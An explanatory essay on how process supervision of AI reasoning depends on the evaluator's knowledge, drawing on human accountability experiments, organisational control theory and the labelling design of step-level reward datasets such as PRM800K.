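# How process supervision depends on what the evaluator knows about good reasoning

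## What an evaluator must know to judge a method

Process supervision trains an AI model with feedback on the individual steps of its reasoning. The model writes out its working, a person or another AI model judges each step, and training makes steps like the approved ones more likely. The main alternative, outcome supervision, uses feedback on the final answer alone. Early comparisons of the two used school mathematics problems and language models, which learn from large bodies of text to produce their own. Long before AI, employers, schools and intelligence agencies had to decide whether to judge people by how they work or by their results.

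The evaluator is the person or model that gives a verdict on each step. The evaluator's standard is the idea of a good step that it uses to reach those verdicts, whether or not anyone has written it down. Process supervision trains a model towards that standard, so the result depends heavily on what the evaluator knows about the task.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Psychologists who study the human case distinguish process accountability, where a person has to answer for how she made a judgment, whatever its result, from outcome accountability, where she has to answer for the result, whatever method produced it. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe these as pure types and say that most working systems combine them, with weights that vary by task. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*,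 give the example of a trader who can profit handsomely from being right within the firm's risk limits but can lose her job for making "too much money" by breaking them.

Process standards for people are sometimes explicit. Under a 2007 directive that Tetlock and Mellers reproduce, American intelligence analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumption, argue logically and consider alternative analyses where appropriate. Accuracy is also on the list, with the caveat that it is sometimes difficult to establish.

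Defenders of process accountability point out that people control their methods but often not their results, so rewarding results can mean rewarding luck. People can also game results. When the food company H. J. Heinz gave division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, the managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services they had not yet received, at a cost to the firm. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that pressure for results pushes people to find strategies that no guideline contains, and that people easily end up following rules about method by rote. Patil and colleagues warn that heavy-handed process accountability can lead to conformity to "inadequate or defective practices". Experimenters can examine this risk by prescribing a good method or a poor one.

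In AI training, the reward is a number that the model is trained to increase. Suppose a model is given a problem x and writes reasoning steps z₁ to z_T and a final answer y. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if a checker finds y correct and 0 otherwise. It defines the process reward as the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t scores step t in light of the problem and the steps so far. If an error at step seven of a ten-step solution makes the final answer wrong, the outcome reward is 0 wherever the error occurred, while the process scores can show its location. Nobody can read every step a model writes during training, so developers often collect verdicts on a sample of steps and train a second model, the process reward model, to predict the verdicts on new steps. Those predictions serve as the scores.

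This extra work is attractive because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one language model only on whether its final answers were correct and another to imitate solutions written by people. The two had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with correct answers, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's, though Uesato and colleagues warn that these figures are noisy. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The answer-trained model reached the correct answer, 12, using the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day", an error that a check of the final answer alone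 would miss.

About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that process supervision also led to more correct final answers on harder problems. They used reward models to pick the best of many candidate solutions to recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. The model trained on step verdicts picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the one trained on final answers. The two training sets differed in size and make-up, but the model trained on step verdicts also did better in a smaller comparison on matched data.

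### The knowledge condition

To judge a method, an evaluator has to know which methods lead to good results, which usually takes more knowledge than recognising a good result. Uesato and colleagues say this explicitly about AI, writing that annotators "need to understand the task" to demonstrate or select good reasoning steps. They give the example of computer chip layout. Anyone with the right instruments can score a finished layout on power consumption and area, but scoring the designer's decisions one by one would take detailed expert knowledge of how to lay out chips.

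A definition of process supervision can hide this condition by assuming it is met. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes process supervision as supplying the ground truth about each step, which requires a human expert or a formal verifier (a program that checks each inference against the rules of a logic) to evaluate every step. This definition assumes that the evaluator's knowledge is complete, so the only remaining concern is the resources that evaluation takes. In practice, the scores usually come from a process reward model, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that such models are learned, so they can be biased or miscalibrated. A reward model that learned from experts has, at best, the knowledge of those experts.

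Organisation theorists studied the same condition decades earlier. Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) draws on two years he spent with the parts division of a large company, where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouse needed about 1,400 people to store and ship them. He explains the difference partly by what each job required people to know. A purchasing agent compared bids for each part, and so never had to work out whether a supplier's way of making it was the most efficient. A warehouse foreman had no price to go by, so he watched the workers, asked why they did a job in a particular way, and corrected them against a well-defined set of rules.

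Ouchi built a two-by-two table from cases like these. Its dimensions are how well the organisation understands the process that turns inputs into results and how well it can measure those results. His "behaviour control" means checking that people follow the right procedure, so it corresponds to process accountability. His "output control" corresponds to outcome accountability.

| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
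|---|---|---|
| **Results easy to measure** | Behaviour control or output control (the Apollo moon programme) | Output control (a women's fashion boutique) |
| **Results hard to measure** | Behaviour control (a tin-can plant) | Ritual, ceremony and "clan" control (a research laboratory) |

In the tin-can plant, managers who see every worker and machine follow the known steps can be sure the cans are good without inspecting any. At the boutique, nobody can write down the rules that make a good fashion buyer, but the owner can measure sales, profit margins, stock turnover and how much each buyer's unsold dresses had to be marked down. Apollo could be controlled through either steps or results, since engineers could specify every step and easily tell whether the capsule had returned. Ouchi says the cheaper form of control should be used in such a case. Because even one failure would have cost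 too much, that meant having hundreds of ground controllers monitor every step.

A research laboratory can rely on neither rules of behaviour nor measured output, because no rules guarantee a discovery and it may take ten, twenty or fifty years before anyone can tell what a discovery is worth. According to Ouchi, the organisation instead selects people whose long training has given them the right values, and maintains those values through seminars, society meetings and publication. He calls this clan control. He also warns against imposing the other forms of control on such work, because a system based on measurements that cannot be reliable will tend to reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior".

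Ouchi argues for his table with illustrations but offers no data. Kirsch tested a related idea on software projects. In *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations* (1996), she argued that earlier theory had left out the controller's own knowledge of the task, and surveyed 96 participants in 32 systems development efforts. The amount of behaviour control depended on an interaction between how far anyone monitored the developers' behaviour and how much the project sponsor (roughly, the manager for whom the team builds the system) knew about systems development. Output control depended on monitoring and on whether outcomes were measurable, and she reported no role for the sponsor's knowledge. This is roughly the asymmetry the knowledge condition predicts. However, the study is small, relies on survey answers, and covers only which controls managers used. It does not show whether knowledgeable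 sponsors judged methods correctly, or what happens when an ignorant sponsor judges them anyway.

### Slips, wrong standards and narrow standards

Ouchi's table has one column for processes that are well understood and another for those that are not. An evaluator of reasoning often belongs in both, because she may know one route to the answer thoroughly and another not at all. It therefore helps to separate the ways her verdict on a step can go wrong.

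Suppose a pupil has to multiply 48 by 52 and writes:

48 × 52 = 50² − 2² = 2,496.

Working out 48 × 52 as 50² − 2² is valid, because 48 is 50 − 2, 52 is 50 + 2, and (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b² for any two numbers. Suppose the marker knows only long multiplication. She looks for 48 × 2 = 96 and 48 × 50 = 2,400, finds two squares that seem unrelated to the question, and marks the first step irrelevant. She has a narrow standard, meaning that she judges the methods she knows correctly but marks down valid methods she does not know. She will make the same mistake whenever she sees this method, for example in 37 × 43 = 40² − 3². A marker who knows the shortcut but disapproves of it, because the class was supposed to practise long multiplication, also has a narrow standard.

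The same cross in the margin could come from a random slip, even if the marker's standard is correct. She may know the rule about squares but be tired or skip a line. If she marked the page again, she would probably accept the step.

The cross could also come from a wrong standard, one that accepts invalid steps or rejects valid ones of a kind the evaluator claims to know. For example, a marker might be confident that she knows the rule about squares but remember it with a plus sign. She would reject 50² − 2² as a sign error and accept 50² + 2² = 2,504, a wrong answer, from the next pupil.

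Slips, wrong standards and narrow standards need different remedies. A majority vote among several markers corrects most slips. If three markers each slip on 10% of steps, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three know only long multiplication, they will vote against a pupil who uses another valid method every time, and their perfect agreement will look like a sign of quality. A vote also fails to correct a wrong standard that the markers share, but anyone who knows the correct rule can expose the error with a few test questions. A narrow standard is harder to detect. A marker who knows only long multiplication may correctly mark a hundred out of a hundred long multiplications. Her defect appears only when the test includes other valid methods, so whoever sets the test has to know some.

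When a model is trained on step verdicts, random slips mostly add noise, but verdicts from a wrong standard teach the model something false. Verdicts from a narrow standard may contain no false mathematics and still teach the model to avoid a good method. An evaluator could realistically give the verdict "irrelevant", since Lightman and colleagues had their labellers mark down steps that were unreasonable as well as steps that were incorrect.

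### When nobody can easily check the result

The marker in the example could discover her mistake by doing the long multiplication herself, getting 2,496, and wondering how a step she had judged irrelevant led to the right number. The marker with the misremembered rule could do the same and see that 2,504 is wrong. A single correct answer proves little about a method, as the face-mask problem shows, but if a method keeps giving the right answer and a standard keeps rejecting it, there is reason to doubt the standard. That reason doesn't depend on the standard itself, and it exists only because someone can check the product.

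People most want process supervision where this kind of check is missing. As a general rule, Uesato and colleagues propose using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and process feedback otherwise. Lightman and colleagues used mathematics problems with easily checked answers, which they expect more complex domains to lack. Political forecasting shows how hard it can be to judge outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers list seven objections to scoring analysts on accuracy, including that a sound warning can look false because policymakers acted on it, and that a forecast conditional on a policy nobody adopted may never be tested. They also ask how to judge an expert who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years but not within five. It collapsed within five, so he was wrong about the timing, but he was still much closer than the consensus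 of his colleagues.

Work whose results are hard to measure belongs in the bottom row of Ouchi's table. It resembles the tin-can plant if the evaluator understands the process well, and the research laboratory if not. That understanding is hard to gain for such work, because people mostly learn which methods work by comparing methods with results. Formal proof is a partial exception, since a verifier can check each inference by rule without waiting to see what follows from it, but most of medicine, law and policy has no comparable check.

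The experiments that favour process supervision come from the top row. They use mathematics problems with known answers, which are closer to Apollo because competent people can follow the steps and anyone can look up the result. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) lists as an open question whether success in mathematics, where errors are relatively unambiguous, will carry over to finding errors in medicine, law, language or biology.

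## Experiments on process accountability when the prescribed method is good or poor

If an evaluator must know which methods work before she can judge people by their methods, process accountability should help people held to a good standard. It should do little for people held to a poor one, and might even harm them. Psychologists have compared process and outcome accountability in experiments for several decades. Most early results favoured process accountability, but in most of those experiments the participants never learned the evaluator's standard.

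### Favourable results under an unstated standard

In a typical experiment, all participants make the same kind of judgment or decision, some under process accountability and others under outcome accountability. Simonson and Staw (1992) used this comparison to study sunk costs, which are money or effort already put into a project that can't be recovered. People often keep investing in a failing project because of these costs. According to the 2014 review by Patil and colleagues, process accountability weakened this tendency.

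Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants for probability judgments about other people's attitudes. In one experiment, process accountability improved calibration. A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. In another experiment, process accountability improved discrimination, which is how well a person's probabilities separate true statements from false ones. However, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that process accountability did not change the overall accuracy of the judgments and led participants to consider irrelevant information more often.

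Other experimenters found that process accountability made people more attentive and more thorough in searching for information. One explanation is that people feel safer when they know a defensible procedure will protect them from blame, whereas pressure for results can cause enough stress to make their thinking rigid. Another is that a demand for results includes no advice on how to achieve them. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

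Patil and colleagues do not find the benefits surprising, given how the experimenters set up the comparison. In the vast majority of the studies they review, the experimenters deliberately kept process-accountable participants unsure of what their evaluators regarded as a good procedure. Outcome-accountable participants often did know the standard, such as the predictions of a statistical model or the judgments of fictitious experts. Someone who has to justify a decision to an evaluator with unknown views has good reason to choose a method that almost anyone would accept. Patil and colleagues cite earlier work in which this uncertainty made people think more systematically and even-handedly.

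These experiments therefore test what happens when people expect to explain themselves. The evaluator's idea of good reasoning has almost no influence, because the participants never learn it. In principle, an evaluator who knew nothing about the task could produce the same benefit, as long as the participants believed she was a competent critic.

Employees usually know the approved procedure. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes process accountability as a continuum from tight to loose. Assembly lines are at the tight end, where rules specify each step of the job. The paper places laboratory experiments at the loose end and likens them to a Rorschach inkblot test, because participants have to interpret for themselves what the evaluator wants. Results from these experiments may not hold at the tight end, where people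 can satisfy the evaluator by doing what she already approves of.

Patil and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage of process accountability could come from how participants were treated. Process-accountable participants usually expected an interview about how they had made their decisions, which may have made them feel that the experimenters valued their contribution. In several studies, outcome-accountable participants met nobody and received a bonus for good results. Process accountability might do worse if it made people feel distrusted, and the researchers cite an experiment in which close monitoring made people less creative.

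More recent studies have also favoured process accountability. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) describes an experiment with 248 participants, including professional regulators and students. Accountability improved the regulators' judgment processes, but the setting was again ambiguous, with conflicting and incomplete information. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, used eye tracking to study financial decisions and found that focusing on process led to better decisions than focusing on outcomes. He also warned that process accountability might cause information overload and make managers dwell on unimportant details.

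### Learning to judge from several cues

To find out when process accountability helps, researchers needed a task in which they controlled which method was correct. Many used a multiple-cue judgment task, in which participants estimate a number from several features, or cues, receive the right answer, and gradually learn how the cues relate to it. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, showed people pictures of bugs and asked them to estimate each bug's toxicity on a scale from 0 to 50. The bugs differed in leg, antenna and wing length and in the number of spots on their backs, and each feature had a value from 0 to 5.

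In an "elemental" task, every feature adds its own fixed amount. If x₁ to x₄ are the values of the four features, the toxicity y is:

y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

Raising x₁ from 0 to 5 always adds 20 points. In a "configural" task, the effect of one feature depends on the others:

y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

Here, raising x₁ from 0 to 5 adds about 2 points when x₂ and x₃ are both 0, but about 32 points when they are both 5.

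People tend to approach these tasks in one of two ways. In cue abstraction, they work out how much each feature matters and add up the contributions, as a teacher might weight an essay's reasoning more than its style. In exemplar memory, they recall similar bugs they have seen and give a similar answer. Adding up contributions works well in elemental tasks, while memory tends to work better in configural ones.

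*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies of this type. Process accountability consistently led to better judgments than outcome accountability in elemental tasks, but had no such advantage in configural tasks. De Langhe and colleagues argue that process accountability improves cue abstraction but leaves exemplar memory unchanged, so it helps only where adding up the cues' contributions is the right method. The size of the effect also depended on participants' analytical intelligence and thinking style.

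Later accounts of the configural result differ. Patil and colleagues write that outcome accountability improved performance on configural tasks, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues report that accuracy was the same under both forms of accountability. In their own summary, de Langhe and colleagues claim only that the advantage of process accountability does not extend to these tasks. On that reading, attention to method neither helped nor harmed performance on them. In its notice of de Langhe's dissertation, *Contingencies*, the Erasmus Research Institute of Management nevertheless argues that evaluating decision makers on their outcomes is justified because most business problems are complex and nonlinear. Equal performance would justify that choice only if outcome accountability were also cheaper or better in some other way.

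There is some evidence that scrutiny harms performance in a related task. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a study by DeCaro and co-workers (2011), who filmed people while they learned to sort items into categories. Filming made them worse at learning categories that required integrating several pieces of information, but not categories that followed a rule. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that people on camera more often abandoned implicit strategies to try explicit rules. If this is right, scrutiny can push people towards methods they can state, even when those methods suit the task badly.

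Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar shift in the bug task. They predicted that having to justify their estimates would move people towards cue abstraction, which would hurt them in the configural version and help them in the elemental one. In their first experiment, 144 people did the configural version, each making 250 estimates with feedback. One group had to explain 20 randomly chosen estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. A closer reproduction gave them a better chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group divided some of its estimates into the amounts due to each feature, and a control group only made estimates. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs without feedback.

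The average error on the new bugs was 6.2 points for those who had explained themselves, 5.7 for those who had divided up their estimates and 5.5 for the control group. To interpret these small differences, Hoffmann and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were between five and six times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. In the second experiment, 110 people did the elemental version, and the errors were 6.2 points with explanations and 5.8 without. These data were about eleven times as likely if explanations brought no improvement as if they did.

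Explaining did not make people more likely to use cue abstraction in either experiment, although it made them slightly less confident immediately afterwards. Hoffmann and colleagues also scored the explanations for how much information they contained, but these scores barely correlated with success on the task (−0.03 and 0.16). An evaluator who rewarded the most informative explanations would have learned almost nothing about who was judging well.

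This null result may be consistent with the earlier benefit in elemental tasks, because the studies made different comparisons. De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability, while Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with no accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues propose, as one interpretation, that outcome accountability makes judgments worse and process accountability makes no difference, which would explain both results. They also give reasons why their experiments might have missed a real effect. Twenty explanations may have been too few to change how people approached 250 judgments, and an interview might have put more pressure on them than a written explanation did. Everyone also earned money for accurate estimates, so even the group that had to explain its judgments had a stake in its results.

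### When the evaluator prescribes a rule

In these tasks, nobody told participants which method to use. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, examined the effect of prescribing a decision rule. They used a version of the multiple-cue task in which cues predict the result only with some probability, so even a good rule sometimes fails. Process accountability encouraged people to stick too closely to the rules, and outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far.

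Which of these errors does more harm depends on how accurate the rule is. Suppose a rule for predicting which of two things will happen is right 70% of the time, and nobody could do better. Someone who gets frustrated with its failures and does the opposite on a random 30% of occasions is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so process accountability would help her if it kept her to the rule. If the world then changes and the rule is right only 40% of the time, someone who notices the change and always does the opposite is right 60% of the time. Process accountability that kept her to the rule would reduce her accuracy to 40%.

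Patil, Tetlock and Mellers conclude that the benefits of process over outcome accountability depend on how effective the prescribed rules are and how much unavoidable uncertainty the task contains. The benefits also depend on group norms. In two further studies, "self-focused" norms reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, and "other-focused" norms reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability. This suggests that process accountability need not lead to blind rule-following, even when the evaluator has prescribed a rule.

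An older experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) fits the same pattern. Participants were given a simple additive rule for a probabilistic task, and those who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use it. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability can motivate people to look for better strategies when the established procedure is inadequate. However, the search helps only if a better strategy exists, and departing from a good rule can make results worse.

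Process accountability can also cause mistakes. According to the same review, Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) found that pressure to justify procedures made people fall for the decoy effect and use narrower strategies. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior version of an option makes people more likely to choose the original. For example, a shopper might be more likely to choose a camera if it is next to a worse one at the same price. She can easily justify her choice with that comparison, even though it doesn't show how the camera compares with its real competitors.

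### A ten-month forecasting tournament

By far the largest of these experiments took place in a forecasting tournament funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the American intelligence community. Between August 2014 and June 2015, Chang and colleagues had 1,850 people forecast political and economic events. The 137 questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015 and whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities, could write their reasons, and could update their forecasts until a question closed.

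Everyone in the main experiment first took a 90-minute online course in a set of guidelines called CHAMPS KNOW. The first word covers general reasoning:

- **C**omparison classes: look at similar past events to see how often such things happen.
- **H**unt for information.
- **A**djust forecasts as news arrives and time passes.
- **M**athematical and statistical models: use them where they exist.
- **P**ost-mortems: review past forecasts, both good and bad.
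- **S**elect the right amount of effort for each question.

The second word covers politics. Forecasters should know the power players, the norms and protocols of institutions, other perspectives such as popular movements, and the wildcards that limit all prediction. The guidelines leave forecasters a lot of freedom. Chang and colleagues compared them to the best-practice advice that trainee doctors receive for diagnosing new patients, and urged forecasters to use their own judgment about which guidelines to stress.

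The researchers then randomly assigned people to three conditions. They told outcome-accountable forecasters that only their accuracy would count. They told process-accountable forecasters that only the quality of their process would count, so bad luck on a question could not hurt their scores. In a hybrid condition, accuracy and process counted equally. Within each condition, some people worked alone and others in teams, but this made no significant difference to the effects of accountability. A fourth, unaccountable control group answered the same questions on a separate platform.

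Chang and colleagues judged process with a score from 0 to 100 that had an "objective" and a "subjective" half. For the objective half, they searched data from the tournament's three previous years for behaviours that predicted accuracy. They chose how many forecasts a person made per question, how many links she included in her written reasons, how often she clicked on news stories on the platform, and how many "key comments" she wrote, which were explanations she herself had marked as particularly useful. Forecasters knew in general terms how the researchers had built this half but not which behaviours it included, so they could not simply add links to raise their scores.

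For the subjective half, trained forecasters from another part of the tournament rated the key comments from one to five on how useful they were for the raters' own forecasts and how insightfully they applied the guidelines. Raters did not see who had written a comment or what probability the author had given. With about eleven raters per comment on average, and a correction for those who were especially harsh or lenient, Chang and colleagues had more evidence for their process standard than most employers could gather.

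They measured accuracy with the Brier score. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the truth (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not) for each possible answer to a question, then adds up the squares. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. On a question with two possible answers, someone who gives 75% to the correct one scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

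The table shows how accurate each condition was when Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts of all its members.

| Condition | What counted | Forecasters | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Process score | 609 | 0.330 |
| Hybrid | Process score and accuracy equally | 622 | 0.297 |
| Outcome | Accuracy | 619 | 0.277 |

The gap between process and outcome accountability was statistically significant but fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. On the separate platform, the unaccountable group scored 0.411 and an outcome-accountable group scored 0.282. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that accountability improves forecasting, but they caution that the comparison is weak because the two groups were not well matched and only the accountable group had received training.

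Chang and colleagues had expected process-accountable forecasters to do better at first, because established practice protects people from common mistakes, and outcome-accountable forecasters to overtake them later, after experimenting and finding out what worked. Individual forecasters in the two conditions were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome-accountable ones did better on later questions. Over the whole season the individual difference was small. It was statistically significant for Brier scores, but not when the researchers measured error as the plain distance between forecast and truth. Individual forecasters in the hybrid condition did about as well as those in the outcome condition throughout.

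This is puzzling if the guidelines were good, since process-accountable forecasters had the strongest incentive to follow them. In the appendix to their paper, Chang and colleagues look at how many CHAMPS KNOW concepts forecasters reported using. Those who reported more were more accurate, by about the same amount in every condition. But the process condition was still less accurate than the outcome condition after accounting for the number of concepts reported. Perhaps careful people both use the guidelines and forecast well, in which case rewarding someone for using the guidelines would not necessarily make her a better forecaster.

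Another result raises doubts about how much the guidelines helped that year. Untrained outcome-accountable forecasters scored 0.269, slightly but not significantly better than the 0.277 of those who had been trained. Chang and colleagues use this comparison to show that training does not explain the differences between conditions, and they cite earlier experiments in which the training did improve accuracy. Individual errors can also cancel out in an average, so the training may have helped individuals without improving the average forecast. But if following the guidelines did little to improve accuracy that year, rewarding people for following them could not have improved it much either.

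#### Better explanations, but not better forecasts

Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Raters could change their own forecasts after reading a key comment and credit the comment for the change. In one example, a forecaster gave military, economic and political reasons why nobody would announce a no-fly zone over Syria. A rater read them and lowered her probability of an announcement from 30% to 15%, which improved her score because no zone was announced.

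Comments by process-accountable forecasters led to such a change 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid condition and 8.2% for the outcome condition. About 85% of these changes made the rater more accurate, and the average improvement per change was about the same for comments from all three conditions.

Raters also found comments from the process and hybrid conditions more useful. The *Appendix*, using more than 105,000 ratings, traces this advantage largely to longer comments that applied more of the guidelines. After accounting for length and the number of concepts used, Chang and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions. The ratings were informative, since more accurate forecasters tended to write comments that raters found more useful. But trained evaluators who read only the reasoning gave higher marks, on average, to process-accountable forecasters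 than to the more accurate outcome-accountable ones. Chang and colleagues warn that people may often misjudge how much they learn from each other's explanations.

#### Was the process standard at fault?

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a defender of process accountability could blame the result on their version of it. The guidelines might have been wrong, too vague, too burdensome or a poor fit for the task, and the feedback might have been too slow. They had only one chance to design each system. They reply that the guidelines had a good record in earlier years of the tournament, but concede that nobody can rule out that better guidelines would have changed the result.

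The feedback did differ. Outcome-accountable forecasters received a new accuracy score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month. Process-accountable forecasters received process scores monthly, and for the first three months they saw examples of good comments instead of ratings of their own. They could see how their questions turned out but did not get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. The rules may also have confused some of them. A copy of their feedback letter in the *Appendix* says at the start that the researchers will judge them on the accuracy of their forecasts, but then describes only process measures. This looks like a mistake, but if the letter was sent in that form, it could have made the two conditions less distinct.

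Chang and colleagues point out that the tournament was also well suited to learning from results. Forecasters faced more than 130 questions in ten months, all with clear answers. The advantage of outcome accountability there is therefore weak evidence about tasks whose results are hard to check.

### How directly these experiments test the standard

The claim that process accountability helps only when the evaluator's standard is correct is partly an inference. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers provide the most direct support, because they link the benefits of process accountability to the effectiveness of the prescribed rule. De Langhe and colleagues instead changed the task, so that the analytical method encouraged by process accountability suited one version but not the other. The tournament used a single set of guidelines, so we cannot separate the effect of judging people by their process from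 the effect of those guidelines.

A more direct test would use a task for which the experimenters know the best rule. They would give some participants that rule and others a plausible but inferior one. Within each group, they would hold some people accountable for how well they followed the rule, some for their accuracy, and some for neither. If the claim is right, accountability for following the rule should improve accuracy under the good rule and reduce it under the poor one, compared with no accountability. Adding a third, narrow rule could test whether people give up valid methods of their own to satisfy the evaluator.

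The word "only" is probably too strong. People benefited from having to explain themselves even in the experiments where the evaluator had not told them what a good explanation was. Expecting to justify a judgment can improve it by making a person think harder, whatever the evaluator knows. This benefit is separate from any guidance the evaluator's standard provides, and it could hide the damage from a poor standard in an experiment that measured only the combined effect.

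A meta-analysis of many experiments could better estimate how large the effects are. Patil and colleagues described one by Vieider and Tetlock as ongoing in 2014, and Chang and colleagues still listed one by Chang, Vieider and Tetlock as in preparation in 2017. But even a large meta-analysis could show little about good and poor standards if, in most of the experiments, the experimenters never told participants the standard.

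## How an evaluator's standard becomes a reward

A person judged on her method may be able to ask what the evaluator wants, but a model in training receives only numbers. People make several decisions to turn an idea of a good step into a number. Lightman and colleagues documented these decisions unusually well for PRM800K, the dataset of step labels used in the experiments described earlier. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

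### Cutting a solution into steps

Before anyone can judge a step, someone has to decide where it begins and ends. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line, so that a program could split the solution at the line breaks. This is easy to do, but a line can contain too little to judge. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which splitting at every blank line makes "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" one step and the equation the next. A labeller who expects every step to contribute something might mark down the first step, while a labeller who objects only to errors would accept it.

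Xiong and colleagues instead gave a language model rules for dividing solutions. Each piece should serve one purpose and follow one line of thought, and a new piece should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as checking the answer. Applying these rules already requires some understanding of the method, because it is hard to tell where a passage has served its purpose without knowing that purpose. The size of the pieces also affects the verdicts, because an evaluator may overlook one unfamiliar move among several ordinary ones in a long piece but would judge it separately if the solution were divided more finely.

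### Instructions and labels

PRM800K labels each step positive, neutral or negative. Lightman and colleagues define a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets these conditions and makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

The instructions for the main phase of labelling told people that checking a step should take no more than about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if they were rusty. They could use a calculator or look up a theorem, but if they needed pencil and paper, or the theorem was too obscure for a quick search, they had to mark the step as bad. A true step that was hard to check therefore got the same label as a false one. This rule makes sense if the aim is to teach a model to explain itself clearly, but it also makes the label depend on what the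 labeller knows, since an expert may see in five seconds what takes someone else ten minutes.

Other parts of the design protected unusual solutions. The instructions allowed labellers to approve a reasonable idea even if it didn't lead to a solution, so that the model could learn to recover from failed attempts. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one path. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) did see a standard solution next to the model's. This probably helps people catch errors in problems they could not solve themselves, but it also makes one method the natural basis for comparison.

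In the main phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple, since step labels then add only the location of the first mistake. The rule also makes a mistaken rejection more harmful, because if a labeller rejects a valid but unfamiliar step, nobody labels the later steps that show its purpose. The annotators for *AutoPRM* also looked for the first significant error, but every later step counted as incorrect, so one mistaken rejection could turn the rest of a valid solution into negative examples.

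Annotation software can further limit the judgments an annotator can record. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, describes a default mode in which the annotator marks the first error and has no neutral option. An annotator who is unsure about a step must either accept it or call it an error.

Even careful evaluators who agree about the mathematics can disagree about where the first error is. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier trained on labels that mark the first step without a justification. ProcessBench, a common test of error detection, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The verifier can therefore be expected to mark an error earlier than the reference labels do when a step is true but unjustified. It marked errors earlier than the reference labels in 158 cases, then 236, then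 379 as training went on. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference in convention explains most of the verifier's gap on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly.

### Validity and progress

Many developers now use judge models to label steps. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 to grade steps for validity ("valid", "minor issue" or "invalid") and for "local progress" ("substantial", "moderate", "minimal" or "harmful"). GPT-5.6 then combined the two grades into one label. The table compares these labels with those of PRM800K.

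| Label | PRM800K (2023) | Judge rubric (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Correct, reasonable, easy to verify, and makes progress | Valid or with a minor issue, and makes substantial progress |
| **Neutral** | Correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress | Clearly neither positive nor negative, such as a valid step with moderate progress |
| **Negative** | Everything else | Invalid, harmful, or clearly repetitive, irrelevant or unproductive |

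A step's validity depends only on the problem and the steps before it, but whether the step makes progress also depends on what could come next. Under the rubric, a step can be rated "substantial" for introducing "a productive strategy" before anyone has carried the strategy out. The judge has to predict whether the strategy will work, and its prompt contains only the problem, the steps so far and the new step.

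Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and its first step is to write the sum again in reverse order below the original. A judge that expects the numbers to be added one by one could call this repetitive and give it a negative label. A judge that knows the trick will see that each number and the one below it add up to 101, so twice the sum is 100 × 101 and the answer is 5,050. Both judges would agree that the step is valid, but they would disagree about whether it makes progress, because only the second knows how it leads to the answer.

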